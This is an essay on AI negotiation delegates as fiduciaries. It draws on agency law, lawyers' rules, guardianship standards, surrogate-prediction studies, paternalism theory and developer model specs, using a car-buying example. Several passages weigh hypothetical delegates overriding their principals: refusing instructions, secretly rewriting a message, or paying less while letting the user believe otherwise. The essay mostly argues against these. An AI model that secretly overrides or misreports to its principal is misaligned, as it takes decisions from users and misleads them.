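Someone who negotiates for another person owes that person legal duties. Courts and professional bodies have had to decide what those duties require when a client gives a foolish instruction or can't be reached, and an AI delegate will face many of the same situations.

### The parts of a representative's duty

A fiduciary is someone who must put another person's interests ahead of their own in matters where that person relies on their judgment. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) gives two reasons the law imposes this duty. Clients are vulnerable because they hand power to someone who usually knows more than they do. Clients also can't write a contract that covers every situation. Ana could never give an agent instructions for every reply the seller might make, so the law requires the agent to act in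 her interest when her instructions don't cover one.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US law that judges often rely on, sets out an agent's duties separately. Loyalty (section 8.01) means acting for the principal's benefit, so an agent buying the car for Ana can't take $200 from the seller for agreeing to a higher price. Care (8.08) means being as competent as agents normally are in similar work, which here would include checking what similar cars sell for. Obedience (8.09) means staying within the authority Ana has given and following her lawful instructions. The agent must also keep her informed (8.11), for example by telling her the seller said the gearbox has started to whine.

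Benthall and Shekman describe two ways of reading loyalty, which can conflict with obedience. Under the obedience model, the fiduciary follows the client's directions. Under the best-interests model, the fiduciary has more discretion but must use it for the client's benefit. They give the example of an email provider that keeps deleted messages for a short time in case the user deleted them by accident. A delegate could similarly hold Ben's angry "forget it, then" for an hour before sending it.

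The Restatement leans towards obedience, though it doesn't require agents to interpret instructions literally. Under section 2.02, an agent's authority depends on how the agent reasonably understands the principal's words and objectives, so Ana's instruction to buy the car for less than $22,000 wouldn't justify immediately offering $21,999.

### A lawyer follows the client's goals

US states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*. Rule 1.2 requires lawyers to follow the client's decisions about objectives, including whether to settle, and to consult the client about means. According to the official comments, clients usually rely on the lawyer's skill in choosing the means, but lawyers usually defer to the client on how much to spend and how much concern to show for others who might be harmed.

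This division suits Ana well. If she gives no instructions about manner, her lawyer can open with a low offer and wait out a silence that she couldn't have borne. If she doesn't want the seller pressed hard, she is showing concern for another person, and the lawyer should respect that even though it costs her money. Rule 2.1 requires candid advice, so the lawyer would first tell her that the seller might well accept $20,000.

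Ben's lawyer has less freedom to behave like Ben. Under the comments on Rule 1.3, a diligent lawyer doesn't have to press every advantage or use offensive tactics. Rule 4.4 forbids methods that have no substantial purpose except to embarrass, delay or burden someone, so the lawyer can't send an insult that Ben wants sent just for pleasure. But suppose Ben would rather pay the dealer $22,000 than pay the seller $21,500, because the seller would gain more from the sale than he would. Whether to accept an offer is Ben's decision, so after warning him that this will cost him $500, the lawyer has to turn down the seller's offer, even though Ben is acting out of spite.

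Rule 1.4, on communication, requires a lawyer to pass on an offer promptly unless the client has already decided whether such an offer is acceptable or has authorised the lawyer to answer it. Ana could therefore approve any price up to $20,500 in advance and hear nothing until the deal was done, although she could withdraw that approval at any time. The comments also let a lawyer delay information if the client would probably react imprudently to hearing it immediately. Ben's lawyer could hold back a provocative message from the seller until Ben had calmed down, but not for the lawyer's own convenience.

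### A broker looks for the best price

Stockbrokers in the United States have narrower duties, and the law doesn't always treat them as fiduciaries. FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, requires them to know the essential facts about each customer (Rule 2090) and to take reasonable care to get the best price that market conditions allow (Rule 5310).

A broker who recommends an investment must also consider the customer's tolerance for risk. Of the professional rules discussed here, this one comes closest to covering temperament, but it concerns the losses a customer can accept, not how the broker speaks to the other side. If Ana would hate to lose the car, her broker should know that and not risk losing it over a last $200. Ben's profile would record his appetite for risk but not his temper.

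The duty to look for the best market might help Ana more than any change of manner. Her broker would check what other sellers were asking, whereas Ana might feel committed to the first seller because she had already taken up an hour of the woman's time. But success under this duty is measured mainly by price. On a stock exchange the buyer never meets the seller, so nobody's goodwill is at stake. Ana would rather give up the last $400 than bargain hard and leave the seller with ill feeling, and a delegate modelled only on a broker would miss this.

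### A guardian decides what someone would want

Guardians decide for people who can't make a decision themselves, and legislators and courts use two standards for how they should do it. Under substituted judgment, the guardian makes the choice that person would make, while under best interests, the guardian makes the choice that would be best for them. These standards are useful for thinking about a delegate, but a guardian's powers are no model for overruling Ana or Ben, who can make their own decisions.

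The Uniform Law Commission's 2017 model guardianship act puts substituted judgment first. A guardian should make the decision the adult would make if able, judging by the adult's directions, preferences, opinions, values and actions. The guardian turns to the adult's best interests only if nobody can tell what the adult would decide, or if that decision would cause unreasonable harm.

A Massachusetts case from 1977 suggests that substituted judgment doesn't require a guardian to mirror a person's temperament, even though past actions count as evidence. Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old man with a profound intellectual disability, had leukaemia, and most patients in his position would have chosen chemotherapy. The court asked what he would choose if he were competent but knew that he would go through the treatment as he really was, frightened and unable to understand why it hurt. It approved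 the decision to withhold chemotherapy. Saikewicz's fear counted because he would have felt it during the treatment. If Ana has always given way to sellers out of fear, that fear should count for much less when someone else negotiates for her, because she won't be in the conversation.

The table shows how each representative would probably treat two instructions. The guardian columns cover the hypothetical case in which Ana and Ben can no longer decide for themselves but had already expressed these wishes.

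| Instruction | Lawyer | Broker | Guardian, substituted judgment | Guardian, best interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: "Pay the $21,200. I don't want her squeezed." | Tells her the seller might take less, then pays | Pays, as on any customer's order | Pays, if Ana would still want to knowing the facts | Tries for less, giving some weight to her wish |
| Ben: "Walk away if she won't take $18,500." | Warns him about the dealer's price, then walks away | Treats $18,500 as a limit and buys nothing above it | Walks away, if Ben would | Keeps talking while the price beats the dealer's |

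Only the representative in the last column can override a clear wish for the sake of a few hundred dollars, and the law does not allow that power over people who can decide for themselves. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 adds that an unwise decision is not enough to show that someone lacks capacity. On this evidence, a delegate that refuses Ana's clear instruction to be generous has no precedent among representatives of competent adults, though this does not settle whether the refusal could be morally justified. None of the representatives in the table has to bargain in the client's own manner, but they differ in how far the client's decisions bind them.

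### How well surrogates predict

Substituted judgment works only if the surrogate correctly predicts what the patient would choose. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies in which patients chose treatments for hypothetical illnesses and their surrogates, often close relatives, tried to predict the choices. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 predictions, the surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. They did no better if the patient had picked them for the role or if the two had talked about the patient's wishes beforehand.

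A randomised trial supports the surprising finding about talking. In *Advance Directives as Acts of Communication* (2001), Ditto and colleagues had some of 401 older outpatients write down their wishes and some discuss them with their surrogates. Neither made the surrogates better at predicting those wishes, but discussion left people feeling better understood in pairs where the patient had no earlier written directive. Ana might likewise leave a friendly setup conversation wrongly convinced that her delegate understands her.

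Part of the problem is projection. Fagerlin and colleagues found in 2001 that surrogates' predictions were closer to what the surrogates wanted for themselves than to what the patients wanted. A language model could easily make a similar error by mistaking its own bargaining habits, learned in training, for Ana's preference.

Even 68 percent may overstate what surrogates know about a particular patient. If 68 percent of patients want a treatment, someone who always answers "yes" is right 68 percent of the time without having met any of them. In a 2007 follow-up article, Shalowitz and colleagues estimated that a rule based on what most people in similar circumstances want would predict about as well as relatives do. In 2024, Brian Earp, David Wendler and others proposed training a language model on a patient's own writing, though they had not built such a system. The 2007 estimate is a reason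 to give all bargaining delegates the same sensible manner until they have good information about their principals, because a bad guess at Ana's wishes could serve her worse than that default.

AI agents' guesses about people are also often wrong. Before the trading in Project Swap, each participant ranked ten books, and their agent tried to predict the ranking after a five-minute chat. Anthropic reports that the agents put 61 percent of pairs in the right order. Ten books make 45 pairs, so an agent got about 27 right on average, while random guessing would get 22 or 23. That is a modest result for a subject as harmless to ask about as taste in books. It can't be compared directly with the relatives' 68 percent, because guessing the majority's choice can raise the score for a medical prediction.

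A medical surrogate has to predict the patient's wishes because the patient can no longer answer, but a delegate can ask its principal. Ana's delegate needs to predict her wishes only for questions it can't reasonably interrupt her with.

### How an AI delegate differs from a human representative

A lawyer who wrongly assumes that a quiet client wants a quick deal harms one client, but a delegate with ten million users that makes the same assumption harms every quiet user. Serving many users also creates conflicts between them. If Ana and Ben use the same product and want the same car in the same week, one company's software would bid on behalf of both. In Project Deal, several of Anthropic's agents bid for a ruby that another was selling.

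Under sections 8.03 and 8.06 of the Restatement, an agent may act for both sides of a deal only if both consent, and the agent must then tell each side about the other and deal fairly with both. The rules for lawyers are stricter. A lawyer can't represent two sides of a negotiation if their interests are fundamentally opposed, and one lawyer's conflict usually extends to the whole firm because colleagues share profits and talk to each other. A provider can isolate two copies of a model more reliably than a firm can isolate two lawyers, so secrets may be less likely to leak, but the provider still has a financial interest in both sides. Meta, for example, owns both Muse and Facebook Marketplace, and could one day represent the buyer and the seller on its own market.

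A provider's interest in revenue can also affect how firmly its delegate bargains, even when the choice appears to be about temperament. Levitt and Syverson's *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (2008) studied nearly 100,000 American home sales and found that estate agents sold their own houses for 3.7 percent more than their clients' and kept them on the market 9.5 days longer. An agent who keeps 1.5 percent of the price earns only $150 from getting a client another $10,000, and may have to work several more weekends to get it. Representatives paid for each completed deal therefore have a reason to behave like Ana, while a provider that advertises savings has a reason to make its delegate hold out for a better price.

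Human representatives also risk punishment. A court can order a disloyal agent to pay the client, and a state can take away a lawyer's licence. Neither threat can deter software. A penalty could deter only the company, which has no such licence to lose.

### What current law provides

The most important legal fact for Ana is that a deal she never saw can bind her. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which every US state except New York has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. The federal E-SIGN Act (2000) similarly protects contracts made by "electronic agents" when their actions are legally attributable to the person bound. If a human agent pays $21,000 after Ana set a limit of $20,000, the seller may be able to hold Ana to the price, but she can recover the extra $1,000 from the agent. If an AI delegate overspends, whether she can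 recover anything will probably depend on the provider's terms of service.

The duties that protect clients of human agents don't automatically apply to an AI delegate. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) explain in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, that US law treats software as an instrument of whoever uses it, so it can't be an agent in the legal sense. They also think courts are unlikely to treat the company behind the software as the user's agent, because an agency relationship requires the user to control what the agent does. This is less certain than they suggest, because the Restatement of Agency requires a right of control, which includes giving new instructions along the way, and Muse's users have something close to that right. But the company would also have to agree to act for the user, and it can deny in its terms that it does.

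Other laws cover only part of the problem. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but Genasci Smith and colleagues note that it has mostly used its AI cases to punish exaggerated advertising. Colorado repealed its broad AI law in May 2026, before it took effect, and replaced it with a narrower one. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner published a draft bill, the AI AGENT Act, that would require providers to register with the commission and forbid them to let an agent benefit them to the user's detriment. It was still a discussion draft in August. In Europe, the Data Governance Act requires companies that broker personal data to act in people's best interests, but brokering data is a different service from buying a car for someone.

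### Proposals for loyal AI

*AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to fill this gap. It defines an AI system as loyal to the extent that it minimises conflicts of interest, discloses any that remain and puts its user's interests first. Its most practical suggestion is that a provider should earn revenue from people's use of its assistant, for example through a subscription, and none that depends on what the assistant does for them.

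Aguirre and colleagues also come closer than anyone else here to recommending mirroring. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an assistant whose user has accidentally booked dinner with both his wife and a visiting secretary-general. The assistant is so loyal that it delays the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues answer that a truly loyal assistant would reflect its user's values, social etiquette and general preferences, and so would care about other people as much as the user does. They would set a minimum for that concern and have the assistant ask the user to reconsider requests that seem wrong. On this view, Ana's delegate would copy her courtesy, but Ben's would copy his contempt only as far as the minimum allowed.

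But learning such values from behaviour is risky. Aguirre and colleagues would ideally derive them from "revealed preferences", meaning the preferences people show through their choices. Benthall and Shekman point out that people may want a fiduciary precisely because they can't act in their own best interest. Many sets of goals can also explain the same behaviour, as with Ana and Clara. Benthall and Shekman suggest combining behaviour with stated preferences, deliberate teaching by the user and legal standards of what a reasonable person would want. They also ask whose interests count before trying to measure them.

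*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) takes a stricter view of loyalty, recommending that agents be trained to be loyal to the principal except where that would break the law. A developer who made an agent act on the developer's own idea of harmlessness, at the principal's expense, would be making it disloyal. By this standard, the considerate agents in Project Swap were disloyal when they accepted worse books for everyone's sake, unless their principals would have wanted that. That criticism is fair against a provider that is generous with its users' money without telling them. But the standard requires more loyalty than lawyers owe their clients, since a lawyer may decline to press every advantage and must refuse some tactics that are legal for the client.

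Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that a developer takes on fiduciary duties by designing an assistant that presents itself as acting for the user and invites long-term reliance. Acting under a conflict of interest is then a breach even if no user loses by it, just as a trustee who invests a trust's money in her own business does wrong even when the business succeeds. The developer must eliminate the conflict, keep it from influencing decisions, or stop the activity. Lange would also require notice and reasons before material changes. An update that made every delegate concede faster would surely count as a material change.

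Lange's account fits an assistant that Ana has used for months, but perhaps not a service she uses once to buy a car. The Stanford proposal would cover both, because Genasci Smith and colleagues attach the duty to any delegated task, within the limits of that task, though they would start with regulated sectors such as health care and finance. Companies would have to disclose commercial ties that could affect the agent, avoid steering users to their own products, use data only for the task unless the user agrees otherwise, and get consent before certain high-stakes actions. These requirements concern whose interests the delegate serves, so a company could meet all of them with a delegate that pays $21,200 or one that holds out for $20,000.

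### The case against information fiduciaries

These proposals draw on the legal scholar Jack Balkin's idea that companies holding large amounts of personal data should be "information fiduciaries", with duties to users like those of doctors and lawyers. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that directors of a company such as Facebook already owe duties to shareholders, and that a business which profits from holding people's attention and selling advertising can't also be loyal to those people. They also argued that a duty weak enough to leave the business intact would do little for users. It might do harm, by making the company seem as trustworthy as a doctor and reducing pressure on governments to limit its power or change how it makes money.

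Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors must obey the law while they pursue profit, so a legal duty to users would take priority as other legal obligations do. He also saw no reason why governments couldn't both impose such duties and enforce competition law. His reply answers the point about shareholders but is less convincing on the business model, because a duty that truly took priority would forbid much of what an advertising company does. Aguirre and colleagues accept this and want the business model to change. Lange responds by limiting the duty to assistants that invite lasting reliance, and offers it as an addition to regulation and competition policy.

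Khan and Pozen's criticism is weaker against a delegate that Ana pays for by subscription, because her task is specific and a court could compare what the delegate did with what she asked for. The criticism still mostly applies if the delegate is free and its owner earns money from advertisers, sellers or the marketplace itself. Enforcement is a problem in both cases. As Genasci Smith and colleagues note, users can't see this kind of disloyalty and each loses little, so private lawsuits won't be enough to prevent it.

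### Signed mandates, check-ins and certification

According to Colliander, the Financial Times reported in October 2026 that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how lawyers press a client's case while respecting a fair outcome. Anthropic declined to comment. A person close to the company told the newspaper that Anthropic had explored having users sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. The company was also weighing how often an agent should check in during a negotiation and how suspicious it should be of other AI agents.

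Other professions also use signed authority. A US broker generally needs written permission before trading at the broker's own discretion. If the customer has named the stock and the amount, the broker may choose the time and price without it, but only until the end of that day. Colliander compares Anthropic's document to a power of attorney, which suggests what the document should contain. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act (2006), the holder must act according to the principal's reasonable expectations if the holder knows them, and otherwise in the principal's best interest. Some powers, such as making gifts, require an express grant. Ana's mandate could work the same way. The delegate would try for a good price by default, and a separate line would let Ana authorise it to concede up to $1,000 if the seller turned out to be her neighbour.

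The mandate should also record how strictly Ana wants the delegate to follow it. When Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients in 1992 how much leeway surrogates should have to override their written wishes, 39 percent said none and 31 percent said complete leeway, so no single default would suit both groups. But people routinely agree to terms they haven't read, so a signature wouldn't prove that Ana had thought about the question, and a signed mandate could easily protect the provider from complaints more than it protects her.

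Frequent check-ins would give users more control in principle, but Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes how people sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests for approval. Anthropic added a mode to its coding tool that lets the user review the whole plan before the agent begins and still interrupt later. For the car, Ana might approve an opening offer of $18,800, a limit of $20,500 and a question about the tyres. The delegate would then contact her only about something the plan didn't cover, such as the gearbox. This arrangement is close to what the comments on the lawyers' rules allow, and it spares her from deciding on each new offer while the seller waits.

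Certification could partly replace the licence that AI agents lack. According to Colliander, the Project Swap report notes that US stockbrokers must seek the best available price and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. It suggests that AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether an agent has understood its client. Skill should be easier to test than understanding, although a provider would need to retake the exam after changing the model.

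A test of a delegate's understanding needs a pass mark, and there is no obvious one to borrow from human representatives. Relatives misjudge patients' wishes about a third of the time, but they still decide for patients because somebody has to. Ana doesn't need anyone to bargain for her, so her delegate could reasonably be held to a higher standard before it may commit her money, and be limited to advising her until then.

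## When a delegate may depart from how its principal would act

No professional rule lets a lawyer or broker refuse a competent client's wish to be generous, but that doesn't settle what an AI delegate should do. One argument is that a delegate must copy its principal. Two others are that it should correct for temperament, one for the principal's sake and the other for fairness. Each of these arguments has a premise that fails in some cases.

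### The argument for copying

1. A delegate's authority to act in Ana's name comes from Ana.
2. That authority covers only what Ana would have done in person.
3. So the delegate must bargain as Ana would have.

The first premise is hard to dispute, because the delegate has no right to spend Ana's money without her permission. The second is mistaken, because what she would do can differ from what she authorises. Someone who hires an interpreter, for example, authorises sentences she could not have spoken herself. And even if a rude seller would have flustered Ana into paying the full $21,500, that doesn't mean she has given anyone permission to pay it.

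The premise becomes true if we replace "would have done" with "has authorised", but then the conclusion changes. The delegate must do what Ana has authorised, which may be to copy her or to be firmer than her. If she has said nothing about manner, the delegate has to interpret her instructions sensibly, and copying her habits needs as much justification as any other interpretation.

The repaired argument also limits when a delegate may correct for its principal's temperament. A delegate isn't authorized to be firm just because it predicts that Ana would approve of firmness if she thought about it, since predicted approval isn't permission either.

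### Manner as an expression of character

A better argument for copying is that people should control what others say in their name. The way Ana treats a seller expresses what kind of person she is, and the seller will judge her by it. So a delegate shouldn't use a manner that isn't its principal's own.

This argument is strong when messages go out from the principal's account, as Matt Robb found when Muse seemed to tease a buyer in his name, and weaker when the seller knows that an AI wrote them. In either case, it supports giving Ana and Ben a veto over how their delegates speak, but it doesn't require the delegates to sound like them, because people can control a message that doesn't sound like them. Someone who asks a friend to soften an angry letter, for example, still decides what to send. The argument also applies better to tone than to price. Ana might be ashamed of a sneering message,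 but few people would think less of her for paying $20,000 instead of $21,200.

People who rely on a delegate's impression of its principal also have a stake in whether it is accurate. Suppose Ben's delegate applies for a room in a shared house and is patient and considerate for two weeks. The housemates choose Ben partly for that reason, then have to live with someone who is less patient and considerate. A car seller who meets Ben for ten minutes loses nothing by such a mistake, but the housemates were misled about something important. They should have been told that an AI was writing, which is easier than making the delegate deliberately rude.

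### The argument for correcting

1. Temperament sometimes pulls people's conduct away from their reflective interest.
2. A delegate can tell when this is happening.
3. The delegate's mistakes cost less than its corrections save.
4. So the delegate should correct for temperament.

The first premise is well supported as long as it includes the word "sometimes". The women in the Stanford experiment, for example, mostly chose well which negotiations to avoid. The second premise is the weakest because it requires knowledge of one particular person, whereas research on many people can support the first. That person's behaviour may not provide this knowledge. Ana and Clara behave identically, but Ana bargains softly mostly because she finds bargaining a strain, and Clara because she cares about sellers' feelings.

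The third premise depends on the second. On the earlier figures, a firm delegate leaves Ana $700 better off and Clara $500 worse off than a soft one would. The table shows the average gain per soft bargainer if some are like Ana and the rest are like Clara.

| Policy | Half are like Ana | 30 percent are like Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Correct nobody | $0 | $0 |
| Correct everybody | +$100 | −$140 |
| Guess, and be right 61 percent of the time | +$116 | −$8 |
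| Ask, and get a true answer | +$350 | +$210 |

The 61 percent is the share of book pairs that agents ordered correctly in Project Swap. Guessing why someone bargains softly could be easier or harder than ordering books. At 61 percent accuracy, guessing is barely better than correcting everyone when half the buyers are like Ana, and it does slight harm when fewer are. Asking helps far more, even if some answers are wrong.

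The averages also don't show who loses money from the errors. Clara loses $500 and gets none of Ana's $700. She may never find out, because the price looks good to her.

The argument works better when the delegate can check for a mistake without guessing at anyone's motives. The delegate can test Ana's belief about the seller's limit by offering less. If Ben has written down a rule for himself, the delegate can compare his latest order with that rule.

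### Whether temperament should decide what people pay

1. People do not choose their temperament.
2. What people do not choose should not decide what they pay.
3. So delegates should remove the effect of temperament on price.

The first premise is largely true. Vukasović and Bratko's *Heritability of Personality* (2015) combined many studies of twins and other relatives and attributed about 40 percent of the variation in personality to genes. Much of the rest comes from experiences that people didn't choose either. The second premise resembles John Rawls's claim in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that the distribution of natural talents is morally arbitrary, although Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions, not single sales.

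Correcting for Ana's temperament takes money from the seller. They are dividing $4,000, so lowering the price from $21,200 to $20,000 costs the seller $1,200. The seller didn't choose her own temperament either, and she may be the shyer or the poorer of the two. If fairness is the reason for correcting, it supports giving both of them equally good delegates rather than giving Ana the toughest bargainer available.

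When a firm delegate saves one car buyer money, other customers may pay for it. Suppose a dealer sells the same model to Ana for $21,200 and to Ben for $20,000, and needs an average of $20,600 to stay in business. If every buyer sends an equally firm delegate, both pay $20,600, so Ben pays the $600 that Ana saves. A supporter of the argument can welcome this result because Ben had no special claim to a discount, but the result gives Ben no reason to use such a delegate.

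A correction that increases the surplus doesn't have to make anyone worse off, as when a delegate asks about the winter tyres that Ana is too embarrassed to mention.

The second premise is also too broad. Outside options, such as a cheap dealer nearby, affect prices all the time, and people rarely choose them. Anyone who defends the premise needs a reason to single out temperament. One possible reason is that a price that reflects the car's condition gives buyers useful information, while one that reflects Ana's fear of silence does not. But that is a reason for fixed prices. Quaker shopkeepers in seventeenth-century England adopted them because they thought it dishonest to ask for more than they would accept.

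### Why Ana's case differs from Ben's

Making Ana's delegate firmer serves Ana, if she wants the money. The seller gets less, but the delegate doesn't represent the seller, who can refuse any offer. Making Ben's delegate gentler is harder to justify in general, because who benefits can vary from one negotiation to another.

When Ben would insult a seller, a courteous delegate may serve him better, because insults can drive sellers away. Courtesy may also serve both sides, because it can prevent a deadlock. In both cases, Ben's own gain is enough reason for the delegate to depart from how he would act.

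But suppose insults work on this seller, who hates conflict. Civil bargaining would get the car for $18,600, and twenty contemptuous messages would get it for $18,300. Ben, calm and fully informed, still wants the messages sent. A delegate that refuses to send them costs him $300 for the seller's sake. The provider may be right to make it refuse, but has to defend the refusal by pointing to the harm to the seller, because it would be false to tell Ben that courtesy would save him money.

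Providers can tell which justification they are relying on by asking whether they would keep a rule if they learned that it cost users money. If they would, the rule exists to protect other people, and they shouldn't advertise it as a benefit to the user.

Rules against lying and threats are easy to defend on these grounds, but a rule against rudeness is harder to defend. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Offense to Others* (1985), weighed how intense and lasting an offence is, and how easily people can avoid it, against the value of the conduct to the person who offends. One rude message that the seller can delete is a minor offence, but an AI can send hundreds through the night without getting tired or bored, which is much more serious. So a provider can defend a ban on harassment more easily than a ban on bluntness.

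People can repair some mistakes more easily than others. If Ana's delegate gets a price that she thinks is too low, she can pay the seller extra when she collects the car, but Ben can't unsend an insult. Firmness can also lose the car altogether, so mistakes about price aren't always repairable. The difference is still a reason to make delegates polite by default while letting them hold out on price.

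### Soft and hard paternalism

Overriding people's decisions for their own good is called paternalism. John Stuart Mill rejected most of it in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that society may use force on a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. But he thought a bystander may pull back a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, others should only warn him, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think properly.

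Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986) develops the distinction between soft and hard paternalism. Soft paternalism allows interference only when a choice isn't substantially voluntary, for example because the person is misinformed, or when temporary interference is needed to find out whether the choice is voluntary. Hard paternalism also allows overriding voluntary choices. Feinberg accepted only soft paternalism. He also thought that a choice should have to be more clearly voluntary when the possible harm is greater or harder to undo. On this view, a delegate has more reason to question an order to end the talks for good than an order to lower the next offer by $100.

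Suppose Ana tells her delegate to pay $21,200. If the delegate tells her the seller might take $20,000, it is only warning her. If it holds the payment until she has read the warning, that is soft paternalism. If she has read the warning and still wants to pay, but the delegate refuses for the sake of her finances, that is hard paternalism. Paying $20,000 and letting her think the seller got the full amount is also hard paternalism.

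Few of these cases involve force, but they can still be paternalistic under Gerald Dworkin's later account. In *Paternalism* (1972), he defined paternalism as interference with a person's liberty for that person's good. In *Paternalism: Some Second Thoughts* (1983), he concluded that usurping the person's decision was enough. A delegate that tells Ben it won't send his insult leaves him free to send it himself, while one that secretly rewrites the message takes the decision away from him without restraining him. The secret rewrite is therefore the more serious wrong, even though it might save Ben more money.

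### Consenting in advance to restraint

Dworkin's earlier article defended some paternalism as a kind of insurance that rational people would take out against their own foreseeable weaknesses. Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) examines people who deliberately protect themselves in this way. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. The crew restrain him against his present will but on his earlier orders, so they don't have to judge how rational he is at that moment.

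Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1983) that the law won't enforce a promise people make to themselves, because the recipient of a promise can always waive it. A third party can solve the problem by refusing to help them break it. In Britain, for example, people can use a scheme called GamStop to exclude themselves from licensed gambling websites for six months, a year or five years, and they can't cancel early. A delegate could hold its principal to a commitment in a similar way.

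The earlier decision isn't always the wiser one. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster became more sceptical of the idea that societies write constitutions when calm to restrain themselves when passions run high, partly because people often write constitutions during crises. Ben could likewise make a strict rule for himself while still upset after another argument.

### Ben cancels his own rule

Suppose Ben has lost the chance to buy two cars by storming out of negotiations. On Friday, while calm, he adds a rule to his mandate. The delegate must wait an hour and ask him again if he orders it to break off talks while the price is below $20,500, even if he cancels the rule in the meantime. On Saturday the seller offers $20,200 and adds that Ben haggles like someone who can't afford a car. Ben writes to his delegate, "Forget the rule. Tell her to keep her rust bucket."

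The price is $1,800 below the dealer's. If the delegate obeys at once and Ben regrets it, he loses the $1,800, assuming that the seller won't deal with him again. If he really wants to leave, the wait costs him only some irritation, which he might pay $50 to avoid. Let *r* be the chance that he would regret leaving. Waiting is better on average when

1,800*r* > 50(1 − *r*)

which is true whenever *r* is above about 2.7 percent.

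However, the same calculation would justify delaying almost anyone's angry order, even if they had never agreed to a delay. Here, Friday's rule also gives the delegate Ben's permission to wait. The delegate should tell him that it is waiting and why, send nothing to the seller, and ask him again after an hour. If he repeats the order, it should end the talks, even if spite is his only reason.

If Ben had set an ordinary limit on Friday, saying nothing about later cancellation, he could cancel it on Saturday like any other instruction. The delegate might remind him once why he set it, and then obey.

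The delegate should also let Ben leave immediately if the seller has just admitted that the car was in a serious crash, because Ben meant his rule to guard against his temper, not to stop him from responding to bad news about the car. The delegate can check for such news more reliably than it can measure how angry he is. The rule restrains only the delegate, and Ben can still telephone the seller himself, so it binds him less tightly than the mast bound Ulysses and is easier to justify.

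A delay can do more damage when anger makes Ben want to buy. Suppose he has capped his offer at $20,500, learns of a rival buyer and orders the delegate to offer $22,500. He would be paying $500 more than the dealer charges to win. But he might sensibly go to $20,800, and he could lose a car he wants during an hour's wait. A good rule might let the delegate match the rival's offer up to $22,000 while it waits for Ben to calm down.

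### What developers' published rules require

Developers already give their models general instructions about such conflicts. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent. The table draws on the constitution and on two accounts of the new Spec, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

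| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate wishes | Interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and ask if they are truly ambiguous | Follow the letter and spirit of a request, and check if the user might not endorse it on reflection |
| Longer-term wellbeing | Consider the user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic | Raise consequences the user may have overlooked and help the user reflect |
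| Autonomy | Voice concerns, then respect users' decisions about their own lives | Do not treat a prediction of what the user will decide as the user's decision |
| Third parties | Be honest and considerate to the other side of a negotiation without representing its interests | Attend to the circumstances of people affected and follow social and professional norms |

Both companies want their models to speak up and then defer, which rules out most secret correcting. OpenAI uses an example close to Ben's, in which a user might later regret sending an angry email. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, GPT can raise the point, but the user decides. This doesn't obviously count against Ben's Friday rule, because Ben made that rule himself and it wasn't a prediction about him. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.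 The angry email is fairly easy because a reminder is very little trouble, but it is much harder to handle two conflicting orders from the same man.

In the constitution, Askell and colleagues accept forms of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn to write it. Ana can likewise leave the haggling to a delegate, unless she has said that she wants to get better at it.

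Neither company asks its models to mirror users. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI has retired most of its detailed style guidance so that style can adapt to what people prefer, but Ben may prefer a delegate whose style differs from his own. The Spec lets a model use memories and earlier conversations to infer what a user wants. According to Mowshowitz, the Spec also warns against generalising too far from them, which is sensible if most of what the model knows about Ben comes from his arguments.

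Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be considerate to the seller without representing her, so it can still politely refuse to go above $19,500. The constitution generally ranks ethical conduct above helpfulness, so Claude should normally refuse if Ben asks it to invent a rival offer. If the counterpart is another AI, Claude should be courteous as long as the other agent is, and may treat it with suspicion if it acts with ill intent.

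OpenAI may give users more control. Mowshowitz notes with regret that users can now explicitly override its rule on controlling side effects. But an insult that Ben orders is an intended effect rather than a side effect, so the change may make little difference to the seller in his case. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe.

### One manner for millions

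A correcting delegate might serve each user well and still cause trouble when millions use it. Mill feared that people who let custom choose for them would stop exercising their own judgment, and that society would lose the "experiments in living" from which it learns. If every delegate haggles in the same approved way, fewer people will discover that some sellers respond to generosity, or that sellers sometimes lower a price they called final.

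Sellers can also adapt if all delegates bargain the same way. Suppose every delegate gets 8 percent off the advertised price. A seller who wants $20,000 will then advertise the car at about $21,740, and the delegates' principals gain nothing. Anyone who buys in person and is too shy to ask for a discount pays $1,740 more than before. Correcting Ana's temperament would thus raise the price for people who share it but have no delegate.

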